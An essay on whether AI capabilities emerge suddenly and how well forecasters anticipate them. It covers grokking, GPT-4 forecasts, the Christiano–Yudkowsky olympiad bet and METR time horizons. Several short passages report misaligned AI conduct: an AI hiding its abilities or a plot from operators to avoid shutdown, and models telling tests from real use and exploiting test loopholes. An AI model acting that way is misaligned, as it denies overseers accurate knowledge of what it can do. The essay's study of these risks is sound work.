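Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, looked for the cause of the jump inside the network. They used Pythia, a set of small open models with copies saved throughout training, and studied ten seeds at each of five sizes. One task was to continue a repeated sequence of numbers. All the models with 160 million or more parameters learned it, but some of the smaller ones never did. When a model learned the task varied from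 seed to seed, but larger models learned it earlier on average. The probability that a model gave to the right token, a continuous measure, stayed very low and then jumped between two successive saved copies, 1,000 steps apart in a run of 143,000.

At the same moment, some of the model's attention heads (the parts of the network that determine which earlier tokens influence the next one) learned a pattern that the task required. When Baherwani and colleagues transferred the attention patterns of 16 heads from the later copy of the model to the earlier one, the earlier copy gained most of the missing ability. This is good evidence that part of the mechanism had changed. The copies are too far apart in training to show whether the change took one step or several hundred, though either would count as sudden for most practical purposes.

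*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of research into the internal workings of AI models, concludes that the choice of measure explains some reported jumps but not all of them. It also describes a theory that overall loss can fall smoothly even if a model learns many small skills abruptly, because it learns them at different times, depending on how rare they are in the training data. Similarly, AI Impacts' historical survey found that narrow features of a product jumped far more often than its general performance. *Understanding AI from the Inside* also covers a controlled experiment in which many attention heads developed gradually but their combined effect on behaviour was abrupt. A sudden change in what a model can do is therefore weak evidence that any one part of it changed suddenly.

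### Grokking: a jump with a visible build-up

Some of the best evidence about warning signs comes from very small networks. In *Grokking*, Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) trained networks on small, artificial problems. Some networks went from chance to perfect accuracy on new examples long after they had memorised their training examples, which the researchers called grokking.

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, studied the inner workings of such a network, whose task was to add two numbers and give the remainder after dividing by 113. They trained it on 30 percent of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers and tested it on the rest. It soon got every training example right, but it did poorly on the others until it had gone through the training data about 10,000 times, when its test accuracy rose to nearly 100 percent.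 Its test loss, a graded measure, also stayed high and then dropped suddenly, so the jump does not disappear when the measure gives partial credit.

The finished network does arithmetic by converting each number into angles, adding the angles like moving the hand of a clock, and reading the answer from where the hand ends up. It does this at five speeds of rotation, or frequencies. Nanda and colleagues used this to define two measures that they could calculate at any point in training. "Restricted loss" is the network's error when they kept only those five frequencies in its output. "Excluded loss" is its error on the training examples when they removed only those five, so it rises as the network comes to depend on them.

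| Passes through the data | What the ordinary test showed | What the two measures showed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1,400 | High loss on new examples | The network was memorising and made no use of the five frequencies |
| 1,400 to 9,400 | No improvement | Excluded loss rose and restricted loss began to fall |
| 9,400 to 14,000 | A sudden drop in loss | Restricted loss kept falling as the network shed its memorised answers |

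The network built the general method during the long flat stretch, but its sudden success came only after the memorised answers stopped interfering. Weight decay, which constantly pushes parameters towards smaller values during training, eventually removed those answers because the general method worked with smaller parameters.

The two measures began changing about 8,000 passes before the ordinary test score did, but in that first experiment nobody could have used them as a forecast. Calculating them required the five frequencies, which Nanda and colleagues found by studying the finished network. They also had no critical value to watch for, and they say they could not have predicted when the leap would come. Fermi, by contrast, knew both the measure and its critical value from theory.

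Someone who trained a similar network a second time would be better placed, because they would know what kind of mechanism to look for. The implications for large language models are less clear. Grokking experiments use tiny data sets that the network sees thousands of times, and *Understanding AI from the Inside* notes that nobody has shown their quantitative results carry over to large-scale training.

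### What OpenAI could forecast about GPT-4

Developers of large models can forecast some things very well. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes a forecast of GPT-4's final loss on a collection of the company's own code, which was not in the training data. The forecasters fitted the curve

$$L(C) = aC^b + c$$

to smaller models, where $C$ here stands for training compute and $a$, $b$ and $c$ are constants. None of these models had used more than a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute. They made the forecast shortly after GPT-4's training began, without using any results from it, and it was highly accurate.

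OpenAI also forecast GPT-4's skill on HumanEval, a set of short programming problems where each program a model writes either passes its tests or fails. This kind of scoring had produced apparent jumps elsewhere. OpenAI avoided them by measuring how often models passed each problem over many attempts and averaging the logarithms of these rates. The average followed a smooth curve as compute increased. Using models with at most a thousandth of GPT-4's compute, OpenAI predicted its results accurately on most groups of problems, though GPT-4 did worse than expected on the easiest group. So a pass-or-fail skill can be predictable if forecasters have enough data to measure small chances of success.

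The method can only forecast problems that smaller models solve at least occasionally, so OpenAI left out the 15 hardest. It cannot predict an ability that smaller models lack entirely, because there is nothing to extrapolate. The report also shows a trend reversing on Hindsight Neglect, a test of whether a model judges a bet by its odds or by how it happened to turn out. Earlier models did worse as they grew, but GPT-4 did well. OpenAI concluded that some capabilities "remain hard to predict".

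One might hope to use the loss, which is predictable, to forecast skills, which often aren't. *A Review of Developmental Interpretability in Large Language Models* (2025) suggests that researchers could identify the loss at which each type of ability tends to appear, and then anticipate when a new model will reach it. This would need evidence like the multiple-choice results described above. It could help a developer who is following others, because somebody has already seen the skill appear, but there is no known threshold for a skill that no model has yet shown.

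The link between loss and ability may also be getting weaker. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) finds that improvements increasingly come from techniques applied after a model's initial training, such as refining it for particular tasks or letting it compute for longer before it answers. A forecast of the initial training loss does not cover these gains.

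### Forecasts made before the event

*Understanding AI from the Inside* observes that nearly all the evidence for early warning signs is retrospective, because researchers find the sign in a finished model and then look for it in earlier copies. It describes one forward-looking method, in which Snell and colleagues gave small models a little extra training on a chosen task, making the ability appear at a smaller scale than it otherwise would. From how this effect varied with the amount of extra training, they could predict whether the ability would appear in models trained with up to four times more compute. That range is useful, but much smaller than the roughly tenfold difference between failure and success in Word in Context. The forecaster also has to choose the task beforehand.

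Some harmful behaviours are so rare that an ordinary test would miss them. The survey reports that Jones and colleagues (2025) estimated how likely a model was to produce such behaviour in response to each request in a small sample, then extrapolated from the riskiest requests to sets up to a thousand times as large. This addresses part of the problem of repeated attempts, but only for behaviours the model can already produce.

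For *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* (2026), Gunner Howe trained 30 tiny language models from different seeds and predicted when each would learn to continue a repeated pattern, such as completing a later "A B" with "C" after seeing "A B C". Earlier research had shown that this skill depends on an attention head that looks at the previous token, so Howe set an alarm to go off when such a head began to form. The skill arrived between steps 5,650 and 7,400, depending on the seed. The alarm typically came 975 steps earlier, or about 15 percent of the training up to that point. A rule based on the training loss was equally good at ranking the models by when they would learn the skill, but it gave only 50 steps' notice.

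Howe then tested the rule, unchanged, on new models. The skill appeared within the predicted interval in all ten wider models and in nine of ten models trained on a different artificial language. But the rule failed on a language where looking at the previous token is useful in itself. There, the alarm went off in all ten models that Howe had prevented from learning the skill. Combining the alarm with early signs in the model's behaviour removed these false alarms. Changing the training settings also altered the gap between alarm and skill, so Howe replaced the fixed 975 steps with a ratio, predicting that the skill appears at about 1.19 times the step at which the alarm goes off. The ratio passed a blind test on five new models.

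These were very small models, and all the forecasts concerned one skill whose precursor researchers already knew. Howe points out that for most worrying capabilities nobody knows the precursor. A developer with one large training run also can't measure false alarms, because it has no comparable models that lack the skill. Even if the ratio held for a large model, the alarm for a skill that emerges at the end of a three-month training run would come only about two weeks before. That might be enough time to pause the run or prepare a test, but hardly enough to invent a new alignment method.

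Bengio and colleagues consider it plausible that AI progress up to 2030 will slow down, continue at its recent rate or accelerate dramatically. They describe present abilities as "jagged", with systems that excel at hard tasks and fail at some simpler ones. They also report that testing before release has become less reliable, because models more often distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in the tests. Dangerous capabilities could therefore go unnoticed until after release, and a skill that grew smoothly throughout training might still surprise its developers, who would first learn of it from users or attackers.

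## A bet on the mathematics olympiad: testing views of continuity with a forecast

In the autumn of 2021 Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky held a series of online debates about how AI would progress in the years before it became extremely powerful. Christiano expected capability to stay close to trends plotted beforehand. Yudkowsky expected more surprises, and thought that a process without any breaks could still look abrupt to the people watching it. They looked for a near-term forecast on which they disagreed, and chose whether an AI would win gold by 2025 at the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), the leading contest for school students. An AI did, which counts in Yudkowsky's favour but is poor evidence about jumps in capability.

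### What they disagreed about

Christiano had set out the gradual view in a 2018 essay, *Takeoff Speeds*. He argued that before anyone builds an incredibly capable AI, someone will probably build a slightly worse one. That AI will already be worth a great deal of money, so companies will build it as soon as they can. Competition also uses up the easy improvements, so a single new idea rarely moves a crowded field very far. Christiano still saw about a one-in-three chance of a fast takeoff, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, a blog summary of the debate.

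Yudkowsky accepted that any technology has a slightly worse precursor, but denied that the precursor's effects would be only slightly smaller. An hour before Chicago Pile-1 went critical, Fermi's team had an almost critical pile that was useless as a source of power. Similarly, an AI that could hide only 95 percent of a plot from its operators would have reason to wait, while one sure of hiding all of it could act.

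Astral Codex Ten describes an imaginary AI whose effective IQ triples every year. Somebody publishes a minor paper in the year it goes from 5 to 15, and society is transformed in the year it goes from 66 to 200. The growth rate is the same in both years, so the AI never jumps relative to its own exponential trend. The abrupt change in its effects comes from a threshold in what a given level of capability lets it do.

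Yudkowsky also gave reasons why observers might miss a smooth rise in capability. Regulators can keep useful AI off the market for years, and an AI that expects people to shut it down may hide what it can do. Economic statistics could then stay flat while capability grew. Both reasons concern the evidence forecasters would have, and they apply whether capability grows smoothly or in jumps.

The best evidence for a jump in capability itself was human evolution. Humans can do vastly more than chimpanzees, although the biological differences are fairly small. Christiano replied that evolution was not selecting chimpanzees for science or technology, so it could leave easy gains in those abilities unused. He argued that AI companies would find such gains early because they select directly for usefulness. Yudkowsky answered that the human case still shows that a small change in design can produce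 many new skills at once. Human evolution shows that such changes exist, but not that AI developers will find one late and all at once.

### Why a bet was hard to find

Christiano offered to bet on almost anything measurable, but Yudkowsky's confident predictions were about what happens after AI far surpasses people, and he was mostly uncertain about the next few years. He also expected well-measured trends to continue, at least for the next step, partly because developers work to raise benchmark scores.

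Ajeya Cotra, an AI forecaster who took part in the debates, suggested betting on how many benchmarks in a chosen basket would break upward from their trends within two or three years. Yudkowsky worried about how to define a break. He also expected both sides to choose their numbers by looking at the same data, since each thought their own view fitted ordinary reality. For example, if AI had been taking less and less time to go from human level to far above it, both sides would say that trend fitted their view.

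Cotra's basket would have been a much better test than the olympiad, because it would have counted jumps directly. The participants could have agreed in advance what counted as a jump, perhaps by measuring its size in years of progress at the previous trend.

Other disagreements could not be settled in time for a bet to be useful. Christiano expected the world economy to speed up visibly before AI transformed it completely, but Yudkowsky could have won a bet against this only once the transformation was under way. Christiano (2022) writes in *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* that they found no clean disagreement of the kind they wanted "that would resolve before the end of days".

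### The terms

The olympiad came up when Yudkowsky said that automated theorem proving had a lot of unused potential, and that an AI winning gold in 2024 would be no surprise at all. Christiano put the chance of a 2024 gold at about 1 percent, then 2 percent, and the chance of one by the end of 2025 at less than 4 percent. The forecasting site Metaculus gave about 8 percent for 2025 and a median date of 2039. Yudkowsky doubled the Metaculus figure to "at least 16%".

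Christiano, a former IMO contestant, then went through ten past contests. Each has six problems, and a gold medal usually takes five correct solutions, but four are enough in some years. A very good theorem prover seemed unlikely to win gold in four of the ten contests. In another four it would be tough but possible, and in two Christiano could imagine a machine doing it. This raised Christiano's forecast, which the 2022 post states in two parts:

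- 8 percent that an AI built before the contest would win gold in 2022, 2023, 2024 or 2025, under the contest's time limits;
- 4 percent that such an AI would solve the single hardest problem in one of those years.

Problem 6 would normally count as the hardest. Problem 3 would count instead if problem 6 was geometry, or if problem 3 was combinatorics (problems about counting and arrangement) and problem 6 was algebra. These exceptions were meant to exclude problems that are easier for machines than for people.

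Yudkowsky's original wording was that the technical capability would exist by the end of 2025, whether or not anyone published the model. After they exchanged emails, Christiano treated the forecast as exactly 16 percent. They bet what Christiano called epistemic credit rather than money.

Christiano later gave more detailed rules on *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*, a question on the prediction market Manifold, where people trade with play money. The AI had 4.5 hours for each day's three problems and got credit only for complete solutions. Its developers could not adjust it after seeing the problems, or make a hundred full-length attempts and report the best.

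### The 2025 result

In July 2025 Google and OpenAI each announced that an experimental language model had solved the same five of the six problems. Each model scored 35 out of 42 points, exactly enough for gold. Christiano confirmed the result, and the Manifold question closed as "yes" on 9 December.

Before the contest, the research group Epoch AI noted in *What will the IMO tell us about AI math capabilities?* that the best general-purpose models could already solve two of six problems on a similar American contest. Its later analysis, *We didn't learn much from the IMO* (2025), argues that luck made the result hard to interpret. Evan Chen, who coaches the US team, rated the difficulty of the five problems that the models solved at 25 or below, and that of the one they missed at 50. Only one other contest since 2000 had so many problems at 25 or below. AlphaProof, a specialised Google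 system, had solved four of the six problems in 2024, including one rated 40, and a general Google model had solved one rated 30 in May 2025. If the 2025 contest had included the usual two hard problems, the models might have solved only four, which is enough for gold in some years but not in others.

Epoch AI credits the models with a gain in reliability. Each had one submission and wrote five proofs with no logical gaps, in ordinary language that no program could check.

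Christiano's forecast about the hardest problem held up. In 2025 that was problem 6, a combinatorics problem, and neither model solved it. In 2024, Google's systems did solve problem 6, but it was algebra and problem 3 was combinatorics. Under the rule about exceptions, problem 3 therefore counted as the hardest, and the systems failed to solve it.

Christiano was less accurate about how an AI would win gold. He had mainly worried that a traditional theorem prover would get lucky in a year when four solutions were enough. Instead, a language model won gold in a year that required five.

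### What a factor of two is worth

A forecast earns credit according to the probability it gave to what happened. By Bayes' rule, someone comparing Yudkowsky's outlook ($Y$) with Christiano's ($P$) should update as follows:

$$\frac{\Pr(Y \mid \text{gold})}{\Pr(P \mid \text{gold})} = \frac{\Pr(Y)}{\Pr(P)} \times \frac{0.16}{0.08}.$$

The result therefore doubles the odds in favour of Yudkowsky's outlook, which is one bit of evidence. Someone who thought the two outlooks equally likely should now give Yudkowsky's a probability of about 67 percent, and someone who had given it 10 percent should move to about 18 percent. If no AI had won, the odds would have moved towards Christiano's outlook by a factor of only 0.92/0.84, or about 1.1.

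Even this probably gives Yudkowsky too much credit. He reached 16 percent by doubling someone else's number, and neither he nor Christiano had spent more than a few hours on the question. Christiano agreed with a commenter that it would be reasonable to update less. He added on Manifold that Yudkowsky had picked the forecast he most disagreed with, so the comparison was not a random sample of their views. But Christiano's first answer of under 4 percent would have made the factor at least four. Christiano discounts that answer because he revised it after reading old olympiad problems, with no new AI result in between.

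None of this distinguishes a jump from a steep climb. Suppose, purely for illustration, that three accounts of AI mathematics gave these chances of a gold by 2025:

| Account of progress | Chance of gold by 2025 |
|---|---|
| Smooth and slow | 8% |
| Smooth and steep | 30% |
| Slow, with a jump before 2025 | 30% |

The gold medal would raise the odds of each of the last two accounts against the slow one by a factor of 3.75, and leave the odds between those two unchanged. To tell those two apart, we have to look at the years in between. By early 2022 an OpenAI theorem prover had solved two olympiad problems. Google's specialised systems solved four out of six in 2024, and language models solved five in 2025. That looks more like gradual progress than a sudden jump, but the comparison is rough because different kinds of system faced different problems.

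*LLM Gold on the IMO was predictable using METR HCAST extrapolation*, a forum post written after the contest, argues that extending METR's smooth trend in time horizons would have made gold look likely. However, it is easy to find such a trend once the result is known.

Christiano had said in advance that the bet would reveal little about continuity, because theorem proving had almost no trend to extrapolate and had attracted little investment, whereas Christiano's argument for smooth progress was about crowded fields. Yet Christiano also planned to raise the probability of a hard takeoff from 30 to 50 percent if an AI won, since an early gold would suggest that engineering effort limits progress more than "a slow march of smooth ML scaling" does. This update multiplies the odds by 2.3, slightly more than the bet itself supports. It seems too large for what happened, since general language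 models won the medal after a year of fairly visible progress. The result better supports Christiano's other planned update, from 25 to 40 percent for transformative AI by 2040, which concerns speed.

### Other forecasters on the same questions

Jacob Steinhardt, a statistician at the University of California, Berkeley, began a broader test in August 2021. Steinhardt paid forecasters on the platform Hypermind to predict the best AI score on four benchmarks in each of the next four Junes. The results for June 2022 were:

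| Benchmark | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 57.1% | 67.5% |
| Recognising actions in short videos | 73.0% | 75.3% |
| Recognising images that an attacker has altered | 70.4% | 66.6% |

The best score on MATH was 6.9 percent when the contest opened. The forecasters expected AI to pass 50 percent in 2025, which Steinhardt found surprisingly bold, but AI passed it in 2022. They overestimated how well AI would do on altered images. These errors in both directions suggest that the forecasters were not simply pessimistic about AI.

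The size of the error on MATH is partly due to the deadline. Google published Minerva, the top-scoring model, at the very end of June, and the forecast would have looked much better with a deadline a week earlier. When the best available score rises in steps, the error at any fixed date depends partly on whether that date falls before or after a release.

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute asked superforecasters (people with excellent records in general forecasting contests) and subject experts how likely an AI was to win gold at the olympiad by 2025. The superforecasters gave a 2.3 percent chance and the experts 8.6 percent. By the reasoning above, the result favours the experts by a factor of about 3.7, more than it favours Yudkowsky over Christiano. Knowing the field helped, though both groups thought gold very unlikely.

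Others had put the probability much higher beforehand. One commenter on Christiano's post gave 30 percent but could not explain why. Another reported betting the new Manifold market down from 58 percent to 40 percent.

| Forecaster | Date | Chance of an AI gold by 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 2022 | 2.3% |
| Christiano | February 2022 | 8% |
| Metaculus | Late 2021 | About 8% |
| Experts in the same tournament | 2022 | 8.6% |
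| Yudkowsky | February 2022 | 16% |
| Manifold, after one early trade | February 2022 | 40% |
| Manifold | 12 July 2025 | 45% |

The questions differed slightly. Metaculus, for instance, also required the developers to release the AI openly, which many of its forecasters may have overlooked. But predictability clearly depended on the forecaster. Oddly, the market's probability of gold had climbed to 82 percent earlier in 2025, then fell to 45 percent three days before the contest began, even though its traders had every public result from the previous four years.

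### The mathematics of 2026

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, found with the company's AI model Claude. The hypothesis, posed in 1859, concerns where a certain function equals zero, which determines how evenly the prime numbers are spread. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, reports that the proof is 17 million lines long and written in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. Independent mathematicians checked it with several programs the next day.

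The forecasts were far off. Williams reports that the Forecasting Research Institute's superforecasters gave a 10 percent chance that anyone would solve any of the remaining Millennium problems by the end of the year. These are famous problems that each carry a million-dollar prize, and the unsolved ones included the Riemann hypothesis. Terence Tao, a leading mathematician, had recently speculated that an AI-assisted proof might come in 2050. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Yudkowsky as saying that forecasters "still had Riemann at 2035 one week earlier".

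They had seen much recent progress. In May an OpenAI model had settled a well-known geometry conjecture by Paul Erdős. In August, as Howlett reported in *No, Anthropic's AI didn't just solve math's hardest problem*, Claude had made significant progress on a problem related to the Riemann hypothesis. In September OpenAI solved the Navier–Stokes problem, another Millennium problem, and in October it released hundreds of results at once. Williams counts 706 results, while Häggström (2026), in *Has the Riemann hypothesis fallen?*, counts 722 manuscripts, including one on a weaker version of the Riemann hypothesis. Häggström still calls the November proof a huge surprise.

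The results from May to November look like very fast progress, but they cannot settle whether it came in steps. The forecasters Yudkowsky mentions were off by about nine years and Tao by 24, but these errors don't measure how far progress ran ahead of its trend, because nobody has a scale on which to plot the difficulty of unsolved problems. A proof is either complete or not, so the hypothesis would have been proved suddenly even if ability had risen steadily.

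Two things make this forecast harder to judge. First, Alpöge used an unreleased model, so outsiders were extrapolating from weaker ones. The same was true of the olympiad. In the announcement that the programmer Simon Willison quotes, OpenAI said it did not plan to release a model with that level of mathematical ability for several months. Second, Alessandro Maria Masullo had shared a long draft proof, written without AI, with other mathematicians months earlier. By his own account, it has problems and is far from ready. Anyone who had seen it had a reason unrelated to AI to expect a proof sooner.

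Selection is another source of error, because AI may first solve the famous problems that happen to suit it, and people then remember those as the surprises. Yudkowsky argues that this does not apply here, because people had named the Riemann hypothesis in advance, more than any other problem, as a warning sign of dangerously advanced AI. This answers the charge of selection well, but it doesn't show that skill in mathematics carries over to other work.

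### How much notice forecasters gave

Grey and Segerie (2025), in *The AI Risk Spectrum*, say that capabilities often emerge faster than experts expect, which leaves safety measures consistently behind. The record in mathematics mostly supports this, but forecasters have also expected too much. They overestimated progress on altered images, and Yudkowsky was prepared to see an olympiad gold in 2024, a year before it happened. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* warns that the field has too few resolved forecasts to measure how reliable its methods are. A dozen or so questions, many about mathematics, are not enough to change that.

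Forecasts of AGI have also mostly moved earlier. Between two surveys of AI researchers a year apart, the median date for machines that outperform people at every task moved 13 years earlier, to 2047. A well-calibrated forecaster should not be able to predict the direction of the next revision, because anyone who expects to move a date earlier next year should move it now. A long series of revisions in one direction therefore suggests that forecasters are updating too slowly. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because one surprise can move every forecast at once, and rewording a survey question can shift the answers by ten to fifteen years.

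For people who must prepare for an event, the most important question is how early forecasters begin to expect it. Yudkowsky once asked a gathering of prominent AI researchers to name the least impressive thing that AI definitely could not do within two years. After a silence, one researcher named Winograd schemas, puzzles that require working out what a pronoun refers to. AI solved them at the stated level the year after the two years ended. Yudkowsky suspects that people can rarely rule out an achievement more than about two years ahead, and he asked Christiano how much warning to expect before AI won an olympiad gold. Christiano answered that it depends on how long and solid the existing trend is, and that theorem proving had hardly any trend to extend.

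By 2025 there was much more of a trend to extrapolate, yet the market probability was still 45 percent three days before the contest. A developer who waits for forecasters to agree that a capability is close may get only days of warning, or none, even if progress towards it has been smooth for years.

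## METR's time horizons: a smooth, steep curve that forecasters underestimated

The people who forecast the olympiad result had almost no trend to extend, but those forecasting how well AI will write software have a much better one, because METR has measured models released since 2019 on a single scale. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa et al., 2025) introduced this scale, the time horizon, which is the length of task an AI can complete at a given success rate, measured by the time a human expert needs. The horizons lie close to a smooth exponential curve, but a forecaster who worked from that curve in January 2026 found the forecast badly out of date by early March.

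### From timed tasks to a horizon

METR starts with a set of self-contained tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with results that a computer can check. Time Horizon 1.1, the version it introduced in January 2026, has 228 tasks that take people between a second and about 30 hours.

METR measures how long a task takes by paying skilled professionals to complete it as quickly as they can. These professionals have about five years of relevant experience on average, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. METR takes the geometric mean of the successful times, which gives less weight to one very slow attempt than an ordinary average would. It has no valid timings for 29 percent of the tasks, as Nguyen and Fithian (2026) note in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, and uses an expert's estimate for those.

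Next, METR gives each AI the same tasks, along with software that lets it run programs and use tools. The AI usually attempts each task six to eight times, and each attempt either passes or fails. METR then fits a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve that falls from near-certain success on short tasks towards zero on long ones. If $p$ is the chance of success on a task that takes a human time $t$, the curve is

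$$\frac{p}{1-p} = \left(\frac{h}{t}\right)^{\beta}.$$

METR chooses the values of $h$ and $\beta$ that make the AI's actual results most likely. When $t = h$, the odds of success are even, so $h$ is the 50 percent horizon. $\beta$ determines how sharply success falls as tasks get longer. At 80 percent success the odds are four to one, so the 80 percent horizon is $h \times 4^{-1/\beta}$. That is a quarter of the 50 percent horizon if $\beta = 1$, and about a tenth if $\beta = 0.6$. In March 2026, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had a 50 percent horizon of about 12 hours but an 80 percent horizon of little more than one hour.

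A two-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take people, and AI systems usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster. An AI's chance of success also varies widely among tasks of similar length. METR's first estimate of the horizon for OpenAI's GPT-5 was about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

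Finally, METR plots each model's horizon against its release date. The logistic fit doesn't use these dates, so any regular growth in the plot comes from the models' results.

### The doubling time

In March 2025 METR reported that the best horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. It had risen from about two seconds for GPT-2 to about an hour for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. An exponential curve fitted these figures much better than a straight line or a hyperbola.

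METR (2026) then revised the set of tasks, adding 73, removing 15 that were mostly confusing, badly scored or easy to cheat on, and raising the number of tasks of eight hours or more from 14 to 31. It re-estimated the horizons of 14 models, and most stayed within the earlier margins of error. But the estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35 and 57 percent while GPT-5's rose by 55 percent, which made the recent trend steeper.

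| Models included | Doubling time, first set of tasks | Doubling time, Time Horizon 1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 onwards | 196 days (162 to 223) | 196 days, using old estimates for models before 2023 |
| 2023 onwards | 165 days (129 to 211) | 131 days (107 to 161) |
| 2024 onwards | 109 days | 89 days |

The ranges in brackets are confidence intervals. If the horizon doubles every 196 days, it grows by a factor of 3.6 in a year. If it doubles every 131 days, the factor is about 7, and if it doubles every 89 days, about 17.

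The estimates for individual models are much less certain than the trend:

| Model | Release | 50 percent horizon | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour | 32 to 106 minutes |
| o3 | April 2025 | 2 hours | 1.2 to 3.4 hours |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours | 2 to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12 hours |
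| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours |

All but the last of these estimates date from January. In March METR corrected a curve-fitting mistake that had made recent models' curves too shallow and so inflated their 50 percent horizons. The correction lowered those horizons by up to 20 percent, and the figure for Opus 4.6 already includes it.

### A kink, with a small jump at most

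The shorter doubling time since 2023 might mean that growth sped up, or only that a few recent models happened to score well. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tests this on four measures:

- METR's 50 percent horizons, on a logarithmic scale;
- the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks;
- an index of several mathematics tests;
- an index based on WeirdML, a test that allows an AI only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools.

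Epoch AI fitted eight curves to each measure. One was a straight line, for steady growth. Two allowed growth to change suddenly, and the other five bent smoothly upwards, some gently and one so steeply that it reached infinity at a fixed date. To compare them, Epoch AI fitted each curve to the earlier models only and checked how well it predicted later ones, mainly those released within the next six months. A curve that merely fits the noise in old data does badly on this test. Epoch AI repeated the test, adding one model to the earlier group each time.

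Growth had sped up on three of the four measures. On those three, the best predictions came from two separate straight lines, one for reasoning models, which write out intermediate working before they answer, and one for all other models. The line for reasoning models was two to three times steeper. On the fourth measure, WeirdML, a single line predicted best. Developers may not have aimed their training at problems as restricted as WeirdML's, but an acceleration would also have been hard to detect, because only about a year of data came from before reasoning models.

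A sudden doubling or tripling of the slope is a kink, but there was probably some jump in level as well. When Epoch AI allowed the second line to start at a different height, it found a one-off gain from reasoning models. There is no sign that this jump was large compared with ordinary growth. *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (Greenblatt, 2025) reported no very large jumps that year, even though developers had greatly expanded the kind of training that produces reasoning models. Several of the smoothly bending curves also predicted well, so the data don't settle whether growth changed pace within a few months or more gradually.

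The choice of scale complicates any claim of this kind. Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that no measure of AI capability has equal units, as degrees Celsius do for heat, so there is no fact about how big a leap a given model was. This is a serious problem for claims of gradual acceleration, because an exponential curve becomes a straight line on a logarithmic scale. A kink is more robust to the choice of scale. Replacing a measure $C$ with a smooth, increasing function $g(C)$ multiplies the slopes just before and just after the kink by the same number, $g'(C)$, so their ratio stays the same.

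That argument fails if the conversion between the two scales bends sharply. Nguyen and Fithian found such a bend when they reanalysed METR's data without assuming that difficulty for an AI rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Between about 2 and 30 minutes, longer tasks were barely harder for AI. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. The leading models crossed most of this range between GPT-4 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, so some of the rapid growth in their horizons in those years probably reflects the scale. Still, when they estimated each AI's ability directly, without converting it into minutes, it followed almost the same curve as METR's horizons.

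### Cotra's forecast for 2026

On 14 January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, who had suggested a basket of benchmarks to Christiano and Yudkowsky and now works at METR, published predictions for the coming year. The best model measured by then, Opus 4.5, had a time horizon of about five hours, and the trend since 2019 implied somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of 2026. Because growth might have sped up recently, Cotra chose a median of 24 hours, with a 20 percent chance of less than about 15 and a 20 percent chance of more than about 40.

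Anthropic released Opus 4.6 in February, only two and a half months after Opus 4.5, and METR estimated its horizon at about 12 hours. The year-end forecast was then only one doubling away, with more than ten months to go. Even at the old doubling time of 196 days, the horizon would reach it in August. By 5 March Cotra had published *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026), which calls the January forecasts "much too conservative". Cotra now guessed that the horizon would be over 100 hours by the end of the year, if a horizon that long could be measured.

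Cotra's forecast already allowed for some acceleration. The trouble was that small differences in the doubling time compound. Starting from a horizon of five hours, a year of growth leads to very different results:

| Assumed doubling time | Horizon a year later |
|---|---|
| 196 days | 18 hours |
| 165 days | 23 hours |
| 131 days | 34 hours |
| 89 days | 86 hours |

METR's original tasks gave a doubling time of 165 days for models since 2023, which leads almost exactly to Cotra's median. Two weeks after the forecast, METR published a revised figure of 131 days, which leads to a horizon near the top of Cotra's range. The 89-day figure, based on models since 2024, leads to a horizon close to the new guess of 100 hours.

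In general, someone who assumes a doubling time $d$ when the real one is $d'$ will be wrong after a time $h$ by a factor of

$$2^{\,h\left(\frac{1}{d'}-\frac{1}{d}\right)}.$$

If forecasters assume a doubling time of 196 days and the real one is 131, their forecast is too low by a factor of 1.9 after one year and 3.6 after two. The error can arise on a smooth curve, without any jump, and it grows the further ahead they forecast.

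Opus 4.6 may have been slightly ahead of the trend. The increase from 5 to 12 hours is about 1.26 doublings, which would have taken 248 days at the old rate but took only about 76. That is a jump of nearly half a year by AI Impacts' measure, or about three months on the 131-day trend. However, both estimates depend on very few tasks. METR (2026), in a note on its modelling assumptions, reports that the horizon of Opus 4.6 falls to 7 hours 11 minutes without the 15 percent of tasks that are public. At that level, the model would be less than a month ahead of the old trend and slightly behind the newer one.

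Almost all of the difference came from RE-Bench, a set of five machine-learning research tasks. A model may have seen the answers to public tasks in training, but Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of them. METR thinks Opus 4.6 is probably just good at this kind of problem. Leaving out the public tasks mostly changes other models' 50 percent horizons by only 5 to 10 percent.

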